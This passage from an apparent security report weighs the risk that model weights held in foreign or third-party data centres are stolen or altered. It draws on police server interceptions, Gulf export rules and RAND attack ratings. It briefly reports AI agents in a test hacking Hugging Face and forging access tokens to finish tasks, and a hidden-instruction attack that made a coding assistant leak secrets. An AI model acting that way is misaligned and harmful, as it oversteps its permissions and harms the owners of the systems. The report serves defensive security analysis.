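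The Dutch then developed a "man-in-the-middle" system, which sits between two computers, reads what they send each other and passes it on. Computer Weekly's *Police intercept evidence from Sky ECC cryptophone network 'unreliable', Antwerp court told* describes a server that the police attached to Sky ECC's equipment at Roubaix for this purpose. A French judge authorized the interception from December 18, 2020, although slides by Oerlemans (2023) give November 18. By the time the police announced the operation on March 9, 2021, they had collected about one billion messages. They decrypted at least half of them within the first month.

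The evidence for the memory copying is fairly strong, because Oerlemans and Royer draw on judgments that cite prosecutors' letters and police reports. Oerlemans and Royer say the technicians developed the technique for a Sky ECC server, and the later decryption makes it very likely that the technicians also used it.

The method is not public, but the server stayed online, so the technicians can't have cut the power and pulled out the memory modules. They probably didn't fit an interposer either, because ordinary servers have to be off for that. They could have run a program with administrator rights, saved the memory through the hypervisor if the server was a virtual machine, or plugged a device into a port that gives direct access to memory. A TEE is designed to block all three methods.

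Dutch prosecutors originally described the Sky ECC hack as a French operation. But according to Leiden University's *Was the Netherlands a key player in the massive Sky ECC hack* (2025), a document that the newspaper de Volkskrant reported on in 2025 shows that Dutch authorities developed the crucial tool and that Dutch police seized the servers in Roubaix. Whether the operation was French matters in court because Dutch judges generally trust that another EU country has followed its own rules and don't review the legality of its investigation.

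Sky ECC seems not to have known that anyone had accessed its network. It denied this even after the police raids (Paul, *Dutch and Belgian Police Raid Premises Linked to SKY ECC Network Hack*).

### Silk Road and other copied servers

Silk Road was an online drug market that used the Tor network to hide the location of its server. In June 2013 the FBI traced the server to a data center in Iceland and asked the Icelandic authorities to copy it secretly. In *Declaration of Christopher Tarbell* (2014), the FBI agent who led the case stated under oath that Reykjavik police obtained a court order and copied the server on July 23. The defense disputed that date. The police confirmed in *Statement from Reykjavik Metropolitan Police regarding Silk Road* (2013) that they had gathered data from the server for the United States.

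The copy contained private messages, sales records and the website's code. Silk Road's operator, Ross Ulbricht, probably didn't notice the copying. According to his log, he had replaced servers after earlier leaks of their addresses, but this server was still in use when the police seized it at the start of October, about ten weeks after the first copy.

The data center had leased the machine to a web-hosting company, which leased it to Ulbricht, so the data center had no direct contract with him. The first copy also led the FBI to a backup server at an American data center, with a similar chain of leases. The FBI served one warrant on the data center and another on the hosting company, and Tarbell says the two produced substantively the same contents. An AI developer is in a similar position if it rents from a GPU cloud housed in another company's data center, because investigators could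 approach either the cloud company or the data center.

Encryption gives files little protection if the key is on the same machine. While investigating Ennetcom, a Dutch company that sold encrypted phones, police copied a server in Canada that apparently held both the encrypted messages and their keys, according to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch digital investigation pushing the boundaries of legality* (2017).

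Keeping data only in memory, which loses its contents without power, doesn't necessarily protect it when authorities seize a server. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch authorities allegedly seize VPN server without a warrant* (2026) reports a VPN company's claim that Dutch authorities took one of its servers from a rack to look for logs. The company is the only source for this account, and it says the server held no logs. Commenters quoted in the article said that investigators normally keep a seized server powered so that a laboratory can copy its memory.

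### The interception of jabber.ru

In October 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service with servers in Germany, saw a warning about an expired security certificate. A certificate proves to a user's device that it has reached the right server, but the expired one was not on the server.

*Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) describes an investigation into the interception of a Russian XMPP messaging service. Someone had obtained extra certificates for the service and placed a man-in-the-middle system on its connections at two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode. The system could read messages and act as any user who logged in. Messages were protected only if they were end-to-end encrypted and both users had checked each other's keys.

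The investigators found no sign that anyone had broken into the servers. At Linode, they found that traffic to the chat service passed through an extra machine. At Hetzner, the server logged a 19-second loss of its network connection on July 18, at about the time somebody obtained new certificates. Someone may have moved a cable, but a change to the network settings could produce the same log entry.

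ValdikSS confirmed that the interception lasted about 90 days and suspected it had lasted up to six months. It stopped shortly after the investigators began testing the network and contacted the hosting companies.

It is not known who was responsible. ValdikSS believed that German police had forced both companies to cooperate, because the alternative was that someone had broken into the internal networks of both. That inference is reasonable, but no order has become public. The Record reported in *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* that neither company nor Germany's domestic intelligence agency had replied before publication. *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, from the chat-software project Snikket, treats both explanations as possible.

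This attack affected network traffic, not the servers' memory or disks. The same technique at an AI data center could expose users' conversations if the users' encrypted connections end there. It would collect the model's weights only if they crossed the tapped connection in a form the attacker could decrypt.

### How far these cases apply to AI servers

The durations in the table are estimates of how long each customer went without noticing.

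| Case | Legal basis | Host's role | What happened to the servers | Time unnoticed | What the interceptors obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EncroChat | French court orders | Had to redirect traffic and not interfere | Copies, then spyware | About 16 months from the first copy; at least a month for the spyware | Nearly 100 million messages by late May 2020 |
| Sky ECC | French court orders, after Belgian and Dutch requests | Unclear | Copies, taps and very probably a live memory copy | About 20 months from the first tap | About one billion messages |
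| Silk Road | Icelandic court order, after a US request | Unclear | Secret copy, then seizure | About ten weeks | Messages, sales records and code |
| jabber.ru | Unknown | Unknown; possibly cooperated | Interception of network traffic | 90 days confirmed, perhaps six months | Access to messages and accounts |

The Sky ECC technique would seriously threaten an AI server that doesn't use a TEE. Copying the processor's memory while the model was loading could capture some of the weights, and perhaps the key that decrypts them all. A copy made an hour later might contain neither, because the weights would have moved to GPU memory and a careful developer would have erased the key.

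If a server used a TEE, investigators would probably need one of the 2025 interposer attacks. A government that directs the operator could arrange one, and the downtime might not expose the attack. French police interrupted EncroChat's service when they installed their tool, and major resellers simply explained the interruption to their customers. OVH's Roubaix data center also had an outage shortly before the EncroChat attack. OVH blamed a faulty router, and Albrecht and colleagues could not tell whether the outage was connected to the attack.

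An AI developer would probably monitor its servers more closely than these companies did, but servers in a large cluster fail so often that one more going offline would attract little attention. The developer would have a better chance of noticing tampering if it checked each shutdown against the faults its own software had recorded.

French judges approved the EncroChat operation partly because they considered the service itself a tool for criminals. A government that wanted a law-abiding developer's model weights would need another justification, most likely national security, and would probably use an intelligence agency.

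If an intelligence agency copied a model for its own use, the operation would be much less likely to become public than these police operations, which came to light largely because prosecutors used the results in court. The agency would have no need to present the evidence at a trial. Even in the police cases, the authorities kept important details secret. *EncroChat*, a legal chronology of the case, explains that French law lets investigators classify their technical methods as defense secrets. The document about the Dutch role in the Sky ECC hack did not emerge until four years after the raids.

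## What changes when a frontier model runs abroad?

A developer that runs its model abroad relies on a foreign government to police the building, and its own government can't enter without that country's permission. The companies behind the largest projects have announced who builds and rents the sites, but not who repairs the servers, who guards them or which model weights they will hold. The published American export rules mainly control who receives and uses the chips, not who can open a server.

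### Three projects at the end of 2026

The first part of Stargate UAE is built but probably not yet in use. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the builder is Khazna, a G42 company, and that the site is entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment.

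OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the cluster, so one of them or a contractor will probably employ the technicians. But The Straits Times reports that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. He could therefore ask his own company to let someone into the building without making any legal demand.

The Saudi projects also have a state owner, since the AI company Humain belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. In October 2026, Humain added 84 megawatts to its plans with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42* names xAI, which makes the Grok models, as the first customer for a roughly 500-megawatt data center.

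Nebius, a GPU cloud company based in Amsterdam, is the first customer of Humain's campus at Neom, a development on the Red Sea (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026). A developer that rents from Nebius could therefore have its weights in a building owned by the Saudi state, with which the developer has no contract.

Under a plan announced in July 2025, Nscale, a British GPU cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, would each own half of the site near Narvik, Norway. OpenAI would be the first customer, and the site would have 230 megawatts of power capacity and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026. In September 2025, Microsoft also agreed to rent capacity in Narvik. The companies may have changed these arrangements since.

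| | Stargate UAE | Humain's Saudi sites | Narvik, under the 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Owner unclear | Owner unclear | Owner unclear |
| Building | Built by Khazna, part of G42 | Humain | Nscale and Aker |
| Chips | Owner unclear; OpenAI and Oracle to operate them | Humain buys at least some | Probably the owners' joint venture |
| Technicians' employer | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
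| Guards' employer | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Frontier weights on site | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

Advanced model weights were probably in the UAE before Stargate UAE was ready, though not necessarily OpenAI's or Anthropic's best. In 2024, Microsoft intended to provide G42 with both chips and model weights, ThePrint reported. In November 2025, Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE, once finished, would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. That doesn't settle where the weights will be, because customers can connect to a model that runs elsewhere.

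### What American export rules require

The United States has gradually given Gulf companies more control over advanced chips. In late 2023 it effectively barred Nvidia's best chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that the first license under the 2025 agreement with the UAE covered chips for data centers that American companies would operate, and none for G42. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 insisted it could safely house and own such chips itself.

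In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on the condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of publishing those requirements, but they don't appear to be public. G42 says its chips will operate under a "Regulated Technology Environment", a compliance system it designed, which was approved under Commerce Department guidelines, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

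The rules for the UAE became looser on July 10, 2026. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud company Core42 can receive advanced AI chips without a license. So can eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI.

The rule sets no requirements for guards, technicians' backgrounds or inspections of server rooms, and it lists no addresses for G42 or Core42. It makes it easier for the American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers. The Commerce Department also keeps an export control officer in the UAE, who works with local authorities to stop buyers from diverting goods. An officer who counted the chips could find that some were missing, but the count would not reveal an interposer in a server that was still in its rack.

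The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. If the companies haven't become American by then, they will have to apply again. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors. American ownership would give US authorities more power over the company, but the data center would still be in the UAE.

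No other country in the Middle East has this status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Humain still needs licenses, so the Commerce Department can attach conditions to each one. The United States usually doesn't require a license to ship AI chips to Norway, so it has no license in which to set security terms.

U.S. export rules no longer have a separate classification for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created one for certain weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule formally removed the classification on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

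The same November rule requires a license to supply AI chips to a data center in any country if the supplier knows the data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100s. This restricts who can use the chips remotely, which is a separate problem from tampering.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes two other arrangements that cover the UAE. The first is an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement between Microsoft and G42, with binding standards for cybersecurity, data protection and export controls. The second is a "Common Operating Picture", which G42 is piloting to show American partners in real time who is using its chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the second arrangement voluntary.

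| Arrangement | Are its terms public? | Known terms on physical access | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain | No | None published | Commerce Department, through reports |
| July 2026 rule for the UAE | Yes | None | Commerce Department, mainly for diversion |
| Microsoft's agreement with G42 | In outline | None published | Unclear |
| G42's Common Operating Picture | In outline | None published | American partners, using G42's system |

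The US government published its conditions for selling certain AI chips to China in the Federal Register, so it could publish the Gulf conditions too. The China conditions include screening remote customers and having an outside laboratory test every shipment before export. Those tests confirm the chips' capabilities but can't show what happens to them after delivery. Publishing the Gulf conditions would at least let a developer see whether they cover repairs and visitors.

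### The argument over the Gulf sites

Critics of the Gulf projects worry about dependence as well as theft. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) compared the plans to America's former reliance on the region's oil in *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*. After the July rule, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) found it unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing its controls, in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*.

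A host government can pressure a developer without touching a server, because it controls power connections and staff visas. A developer that could move the work elsewhere would be less vulnerable, but a spare gigawatt of data center capacity is hard to find.

Supporters answer that the Gulf states depend on the United States more than it depends on them, because they need a steady supply of new American chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, describes their investment as a huge bet on Nvidia. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers in return for access to the technology. Its ambassador in Washington says the country is "not hedging". On this view, a government caught stealing weights would lose far more than it gained.

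Supporters also present security as part of the deal. Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, has called for a "verified" system of controls that includes physical security, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Tech Leaders Discuss Next Phase of Bilateral AI Partnership*. This is the right goal, but outsiders can't yet judge whether G42 has met it because the detailed terms aren't public.

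The other main argument for the projects is that refusing them would push the Gulf toward Chinese suppliers. There is some evidence for this. *Trump’s AI thaw*, from the European foreign policy think tank ECFR, recounts that after the 2023 export limits, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no restrictions. But it notes that Gulf policymakers preferred American technology, and the UAE later gave up Chinese ties to get it. Withholding chips for a time seems to have strengthened Washington's negotiating position, though a permanent refusal might have weakened it.

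Even if the argument about China is correct, it mainly supports selling chips. It doesn't require a developer to store its best weights in the Gulf. The developer could serve Gulf customers from Europe, adding roughly a tenth of a second to each exchange, or run a weaker model locally. Some customers would object, especially governments that want their data kept in their own country.

### Would the threat of losing chips deter secret tampering?

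The supporters' deterrence argument works best against an act that everyone can see. If a host government tampers secretly, it loses its chip supply only if somebody finds the tampering, traces it to the government and decides to punish it. Suppose that *V* is the value of the weights to the host, *L* is what it would lose if punished, and *p* is the chance of punishment. A government that cares only about the expected result would tamper if:

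V > p × L

The host keeps *V* even if it is caught, because nobody can take back every copy.

As an illustration, suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to the host and punishment would cost it $30 billion, the reported cost of Stargate UAE. The threat deters tampering only if *p* is above 2 ÷ 30, or about 6.7 percent. That looks easy to achieve, but *p* combines three separate chances:

p = chance of discovery × chance of tracing it to the government × chance of punishment

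| Discovery | Traced to the government | Punished | p | Expected loss | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% | $2.25 billion | Just barely |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% | $0.75 billion | No |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% | $2.4 billion | Just barely |

These figures are invented, but they show why a very large penalty may not be enough. The chance of discovery could well be low. European police copied EncroChat's servers more than a year before the company noticed anything. Even if an investigator found an interposer, the government could blame a corrupt technician or a foreign spy.

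The United States might also hesitate to punish a close partner. The UAE hosts American troops, and the July rule values the country's investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. The rule also provides for a favorable review of chip exports involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investor. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule and its possible security risks. A host might reasonably doubt that the United States would impose a complete cutoff in response to tampering, although none of this shows that it would overlook the tampering.

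The value of the weights is also uncertain. A host that can already pay to use the model gains less from stealing it, and a stolen model may be out of date within months. But a stolen copy lets the host remove the developer's restrictions and keep its use private. The host could also keep using the copy if it lost access to the developer's service, so threatening a cutoff could give a nervous government a reason to make a copy in advance.

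The threat of cutting off chip shipments is likely to deter a host less as it accumulates chips. At first the host has little hardware and expects much more, so it would lose a lot in a cutoff. After several years it might have enough chips to run a stolen model for a long time. Better Chinese chips would weaken the threat further. The 2027 expiry date for G42 helps because it gives American officials a regular reason to review the company's conduct before allowing more shipments.

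### Open seizure in a crisis

In an open seizure, the host government sends police or soldiers into the data center or orders the operator to hand over control. Others will almost certainly know who did it, so the threat of cutting off the host's chip supply is a much stronger deterrent than it is against covert tampering, unless the host has already broken with the United States or is fighting for its survival and no longer cares about future chips.

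The hardware would be a large part of what the host gained. At the ratio of GPUs to power planned for Narvik, 200 megawatts would power about 87,000 GPUs. The host could use them to run openly available models even if it got no secret weights. Breakdowns would gradually shrink the cluster, because the host could no longer buy replacements legally.

The weights would be harder to take this way. A developer that saw the seizure coming could shut down its servers and refuse to release the keys to the stored files. But if soldiers arrived without warning and kept the power on, the machines would still have the weights in memory, and specialists could take their time working on them.

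| Safeguard | Against secret tampering | Against open seizure |
|---|---|---|
| American operator and technicians | Fewer insiders whom the host can direct | Staff may be able to shut servers down first |
| Export control officer | Little help, since no chips go missing | Can report it but not stop it |
| G42's Common Operating Picture | Could show unauthorized use, but not a memory tap | No help once the host disconnects it |
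| Threat to withhold future chips | Only if someone discovers and punishes the tampering | Strong, unless the host has already broken with Washington |
| Decryption keys kept abroad | Partial, since an attacker can try to capture a key in use | Strong for stored files, weak for running servers |
| Only weaker models on site | Limits the loss | Limits the loss of weights, but not of chips |

War adds another danger. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran's armed forces later named Stargate UAE as a potential target, and Reuters' sources placed it near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Emirati officials have considered adding air defenses, putting some facilities underground and spreading the rest of the campus across the country. These measures would protect the servers from missiles but not from tampering by the host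 country. Spreading the campus out would also mean more buildings to guard and more technicians to vet.

An attack could also make secret tampering easier. If an American operator evacuated its staff, local guards might be alone with the servers for days. The host could then open the machines without announcing a seizure, and the operator could easily blame the attack for any server that had gone offline. A developer returning to the site would have good reason to inspect the hardware before loading its weights again.

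## How does physical tampering compare with other ways to steal a model?

For most attackers, tampering with a server is harder than stealing a password, exploiting a software flaw or recruiting one of the developer's employees. The exceptions are data center operators and governments that can direct them, since they already control the building and the machines. The cheap interposers of 2025 probably helped criminals and insiders more than intelligence services, which could already afford more expensive equipment.

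### What each attacker has and lacks

The table assumes that the developer uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), so an attacker needs both physical access and administrator rights. The ratings are rough judgments. The attacker needs all five things, so the weakest rating in each row matters most.

| Attacker | Hands on the hardware | Administrator rights | Skill | Time | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
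| Lone technician | Strong: opens servers for a living | Weak: another team has them | Weak: needs a finished device and instructions | Partial: gets repair visits but can't choose the server | Partial: looks routine, but cameras and logs record the visit |
| Criminal group | Weak: has to recruit an insider | Partial: can steal passwords | Partial: can hire specialists | Partial: depends on the insider's shifts | Weak: several people know, and a sale may expose them |
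| Dishonest operator | Strong: runs the building | Strong: employs the administrators | Partial: has engineers, but few who know these attacks | Strong: schedules the downtime | Partial: controls the logs, but employees may talk |
| Foreign intelligence service | Partial: has to recruit someone or intercept a shipment | Partial: can hack an administrator's account | Strong: has specialists and can prepare for years | Partial: can wait, but each visit is short | Strong: works covertly as a matter of routine |
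| Host state directing the operator | Strong: can order staff to open the rack | Strong: can order administrators to help | Strong if it has a capable intelligence service | Strong: can choose the server and the hour | Strong: can often forbid staff to talk |

A technician acting alone is unlikely to succeed, except perhaps with a machine on the repair bench. Somebody else could supply a ready-made device and an administrator's password, but then at least two people would be involved.

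A criminal group that can steal an administrator's password has little reason to recruit a technician, unless a TEE blocks the administrator from reading the weights. After stealing the weights, the group would still need a buyer or enough AI servers to run the model. Extortion might be easier, because the group could threaten to publish the weights without running the model.

A foreign intelligence service could carry out the attack, but would probably save it for a few important targets, because it has to get somebody into a guarded building and a failed attempt could expose a recruit who took years to cultivate. A host state doesn't have this problem. Its main weaknesses are foreign employees who might report what they saw and, in smaller countries, a lack of hardware specialists, though it could hire some or ask an ally for help. Tampering is therefore most plausible for a host state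 that directs the operator.

### RAND's ratings from 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scored how likely each of 38 attack methods is to succeed for five classes of attacker, from amateurs (OC1) to top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5). A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The table gives the scores most relevant to this comparison.

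| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting past locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Defeating physical hardware protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Compromising services and equipment the target uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
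| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking people into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Turning limited access into wider access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

These scores are expert judgments. RAND interviewed 32 people, most of whom commented on fewer than half of the methods. They broadly agreed about ordinary hacking but gave very different answers about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. However, they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

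The scores are also for an easier target than a hyperscale data center. RAND assumed an average technology company with only basic security, and counted an attack as successful if it directly helped the attacker get closer to the weights. A 4 for bribery therefore doesn't mean that most bribes would let the attacker steal a model.

The high scores for compromised equipment should also be read with care, because the category includes software such as operating systems and chat programs. A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separated hardware from software. Its experts rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every class of attacker, but considered hardware tampering much harder for the two weakest classes.

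An interposer attack combines several of RAND's methods. The closest matches are direct physical access, defeating hardware protections, and turning limited access into administrator rights. If these steps are independent, then:

chance of completing all three = access × hardware × administrator rights

For criminal groups and insiders (OC3), the second of the three scores is only 1, so the combined chance of success is at most 60% × 20% × 100%, or 12 percent. The same calculation gives 6 to 24 percent for OC4 and 19 to 48 percent for OC5. By comparison, an OC3 attacker has a 64 to 100 percent chance of tricking an employee and then widening the access gained.

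RAND published its scores more than a year before the cheap interposers appeared. If these devices raise the hardware score for OC3 from 1 to 4, the chance of completing all three steps becomes 19 to 48 percent, the same range as for the most capable states in 2024. This probably overstates the danger, because each score is for the most capable attacker in its class, and the insider who can reach the server may not be the hacker who can get administrator rights. But the calculation shows how much of the earlier difficulty came from the hardware step.

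No updated scores for stealing weights seem to be public. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published findings about algorithmic insights, the techniques developers use to build better models. The experts in that study considered human intelligence (spying through people) the greatest concern. That finding doesn't apply directly to weights, because an employee can reveal a technique in a short conversation but can't convey a trillion numbers that way.

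*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, doesn't fill the gap either. It covers the computing systems and leaves the building, its staff and the supply chain to a related project.

### Remote intrusion, stolen credentials, bribes and distillation

**Remote intrusion.** A hacker can attack from another country and try again after a failure, whereas someone who fails while tampering with a server in person may leave a device behind and become a suspect. AI may also be making remote attacks cheaper. In July 2026, OpenAI models acting on their own during a test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models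 Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the models also got into a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform.

*OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI models that were supposed to look up public data broke into live systems, forged access tokens and took non-public records. These incidents are good evidence that AI agents can carry out intrusions, but they don't show that anyone can get a frontier model's weights this way. A remote thief still has to move terabytes out of the building, and IAPS considers this one of the defender's main advantages.

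**Stolen credentials.** A thief with the right login may not need a software flaw. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials. The study cites CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's AI coding assistant reveal secrets from private code, including keys to Amazon's cloud. The thief's access depends on whose login was stolen. A TEE should stop an operator's administrator from reading the weights, but it won't necessarily stop someone who logs in as one of the developer's engineers.

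An attacker could avoid the hardware attack altogether by **bribing one of the developer's employees**, since some of them may be able to read the weights as part of their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to the 2023 arrests of US Navy sailors accused of sending information to China for money. Those arrests show that states still recruit insiders this way, but not that they have done so at an AI company. The trade-secret case against Ding, the Google engineer, does involve an AI company but did not depend on a bribe. Developers can make bribery harder by letting fewer employees copy the weights. The data center operator's staff would then account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

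In distillation, a company trains its own model on answers from another company's model. This requires only access to the service, so nobody has to enter a building or break into a computer. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

RAND's low scores for distillation now look doubtful for a rival that wants only some of a model's abilities, and RAND warned that this kind of attack could change very rapidly. But distillation produces only an imitation of the model. An intelligence service that wants to study exactly how the model behaves, or remove its restrictions without losing any ability, would still prefer a copy of the original weights.

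### Why tampering may be unlikely

The number of people involved is a serious obstacle. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer argues that an interposer attack at a hyperscaler would involve a chain of people who know what is happening, any of whom might leave traces or report it. If *n* people know and each independently has a chance *r* of reporting the attack, then:

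chance that somebody reports it = 1 − (1 − r)^n

With *r* at 10 percent, the chance is 19 percent for two people and 41 percent for five. A technician who unknowingly installs a tampered part doesn't count towards *n*, and a secrecy order may reduce *r*. The argument therefore applies most strongly to criminals and dishonest operators.

Attackers also have less noticeable options than physical tampering. Most AI services still run without a TEE, so an administrator may be able to read some of the weights without touching the server. The Ritual engineer adds that even with a TEE, one privileged insider could attack some systems through their startup software, by tampering with the firmware build process or with configuration data the TEE doesn't check.

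States may not need to touch the hardware either. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found that neither existing data centers nor AI companies are secure enough to stop states from stealing model weights. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI while defending it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Both assessments suggest that an intelligence service would have several ways to steal a model, though neither shows that such theft is common.

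### Why it may be becoming likelier

Cheaper equipment matters more to attackers with small budgets. The old price of an interposer might have deterred a small criminal group, but it would hardly have deterred a major intelligence service. RAND points out that states reuse the attack tools they develop, so each additional operation costs much less than developing the tools.

Stronger remote defenses could also push attackers towards the hardware. If a developer limited the traffic leaving its servers to one megabyte per second, copying 2,000 gigabytes of weights would take about 23 days, even if the thief used all of that bandwidth. An operator who already has the encrypted files could avoid this limit by stealing a 32-byte decryption key through the hardware.

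RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) goes further and proposes buildings in which some connections carry data in only one direction. If more sites adopt such measures, staff with physical access to the machines will become relatively more attractive targets, although RAND's design restricts that access too.

There is no public evidence that attackers have shifted from remote theft to physical tampering, and the trend could go the other way. If AI agents find software flaws faster than companies can fix them, remote theft will get easier and attackers will have less reason to visit a data center. The argument that attackers will move to hardware depends on defenders using AI to close remote routes faster than attackers use it to open new ones.

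It is clearer that the potential gain from theft is growing. FAI describes an "unprecedented concentration of value" in the data centers that train frontier models, where weights, training data and proprietary algorithms are stored together. A more capable model is also worth more to a thief, which could justify an operation that once seemed too expensive or risky.

TEEs may increase the reward for tampering if developers trust them enough to put valuable weights in data centers they would otherwise avoid. Schneier notes that secure enclaves, another name for TEEs, are supposed to protect against attackers with physical access. A developer who believed this without knowing which attacks the chipmakers exclude could put its best model within reach of people it has no reason to trust.

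### Would an operator risk its own business?

Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company that attacked its own servers would lose more from the damage to its reputation than it gained. The Ritual engineer quotes Dionna Glaze as saying that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business." As with a host government, this risk deters the company only if the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss is greater than the gain.

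Suppose the weights are worth $2 billion to the operator. A hyperscaler that would lose $40 billion of business if exposed has good reason not to tamper if the chance of exposure is above 5 percent. A small GPU cloud worth $1 billion can't lose more than $1 billion, so on this calculation even certain exposure would not deter it, though its executives might still fear prison. The threat of lost business is therefore a much stronger deterrent for Amazon or Microsoft than for a new company with large debts and few customers.

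It also requires customers to find out and be able to leave, which is difficult when spare computing capacity is scarce.

A data center operator's possible losses give it a reason to vet and watch its staff, but they do little to restrain a rogue employee, who weighs a bribe against the risk of dismissal and prison. An operator that discovers tampering also has a reason to keep quiet about it. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no connection to a foreign government. OpenAI is a developer, but an operator could make a similar decision about a dishonest technician.

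A secret government order changes the calculation completely, because the operator no longer needs to gain anything from the attack. It has a financial reason to comply if:

penalty for refusing > chance of exposure × loss from exposure

Secrecy rules reduce the chance of exposure, and the operator can later tell its customers that it had no choice, which may reduce the loss. An operator that refuses may face fines, prison or the loss of its license. A company with good lawyers in a country with independent courts might still fight the order, but a state-owned operator probably would not. The Ritual engineer acknowledges that the economic argument relies on a particular legal and business setting and doesn't carry over neatly to a server in another country.

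### If the aim is to alter the model

An attacker who wants to change a model's behavior may only need to alter a few weights, as Eclypsium's demonstrations showed. Because the attacker doesn't have to take terabytes out of the building, the model's size protects it much less, and limits on outgoing traffic don't help.

Other parts of the attack become harder. A thief needs to succeed only once, but an alteration made in a server's memory disappears when the server reloads a clean copy of the weights. It also affects only that copy. Suppose that a service runs 1,000 copies of a model and sends each request to one at random. If an attacker alters one copy, a user who makes 20 requests has this chance of reaching it:

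1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

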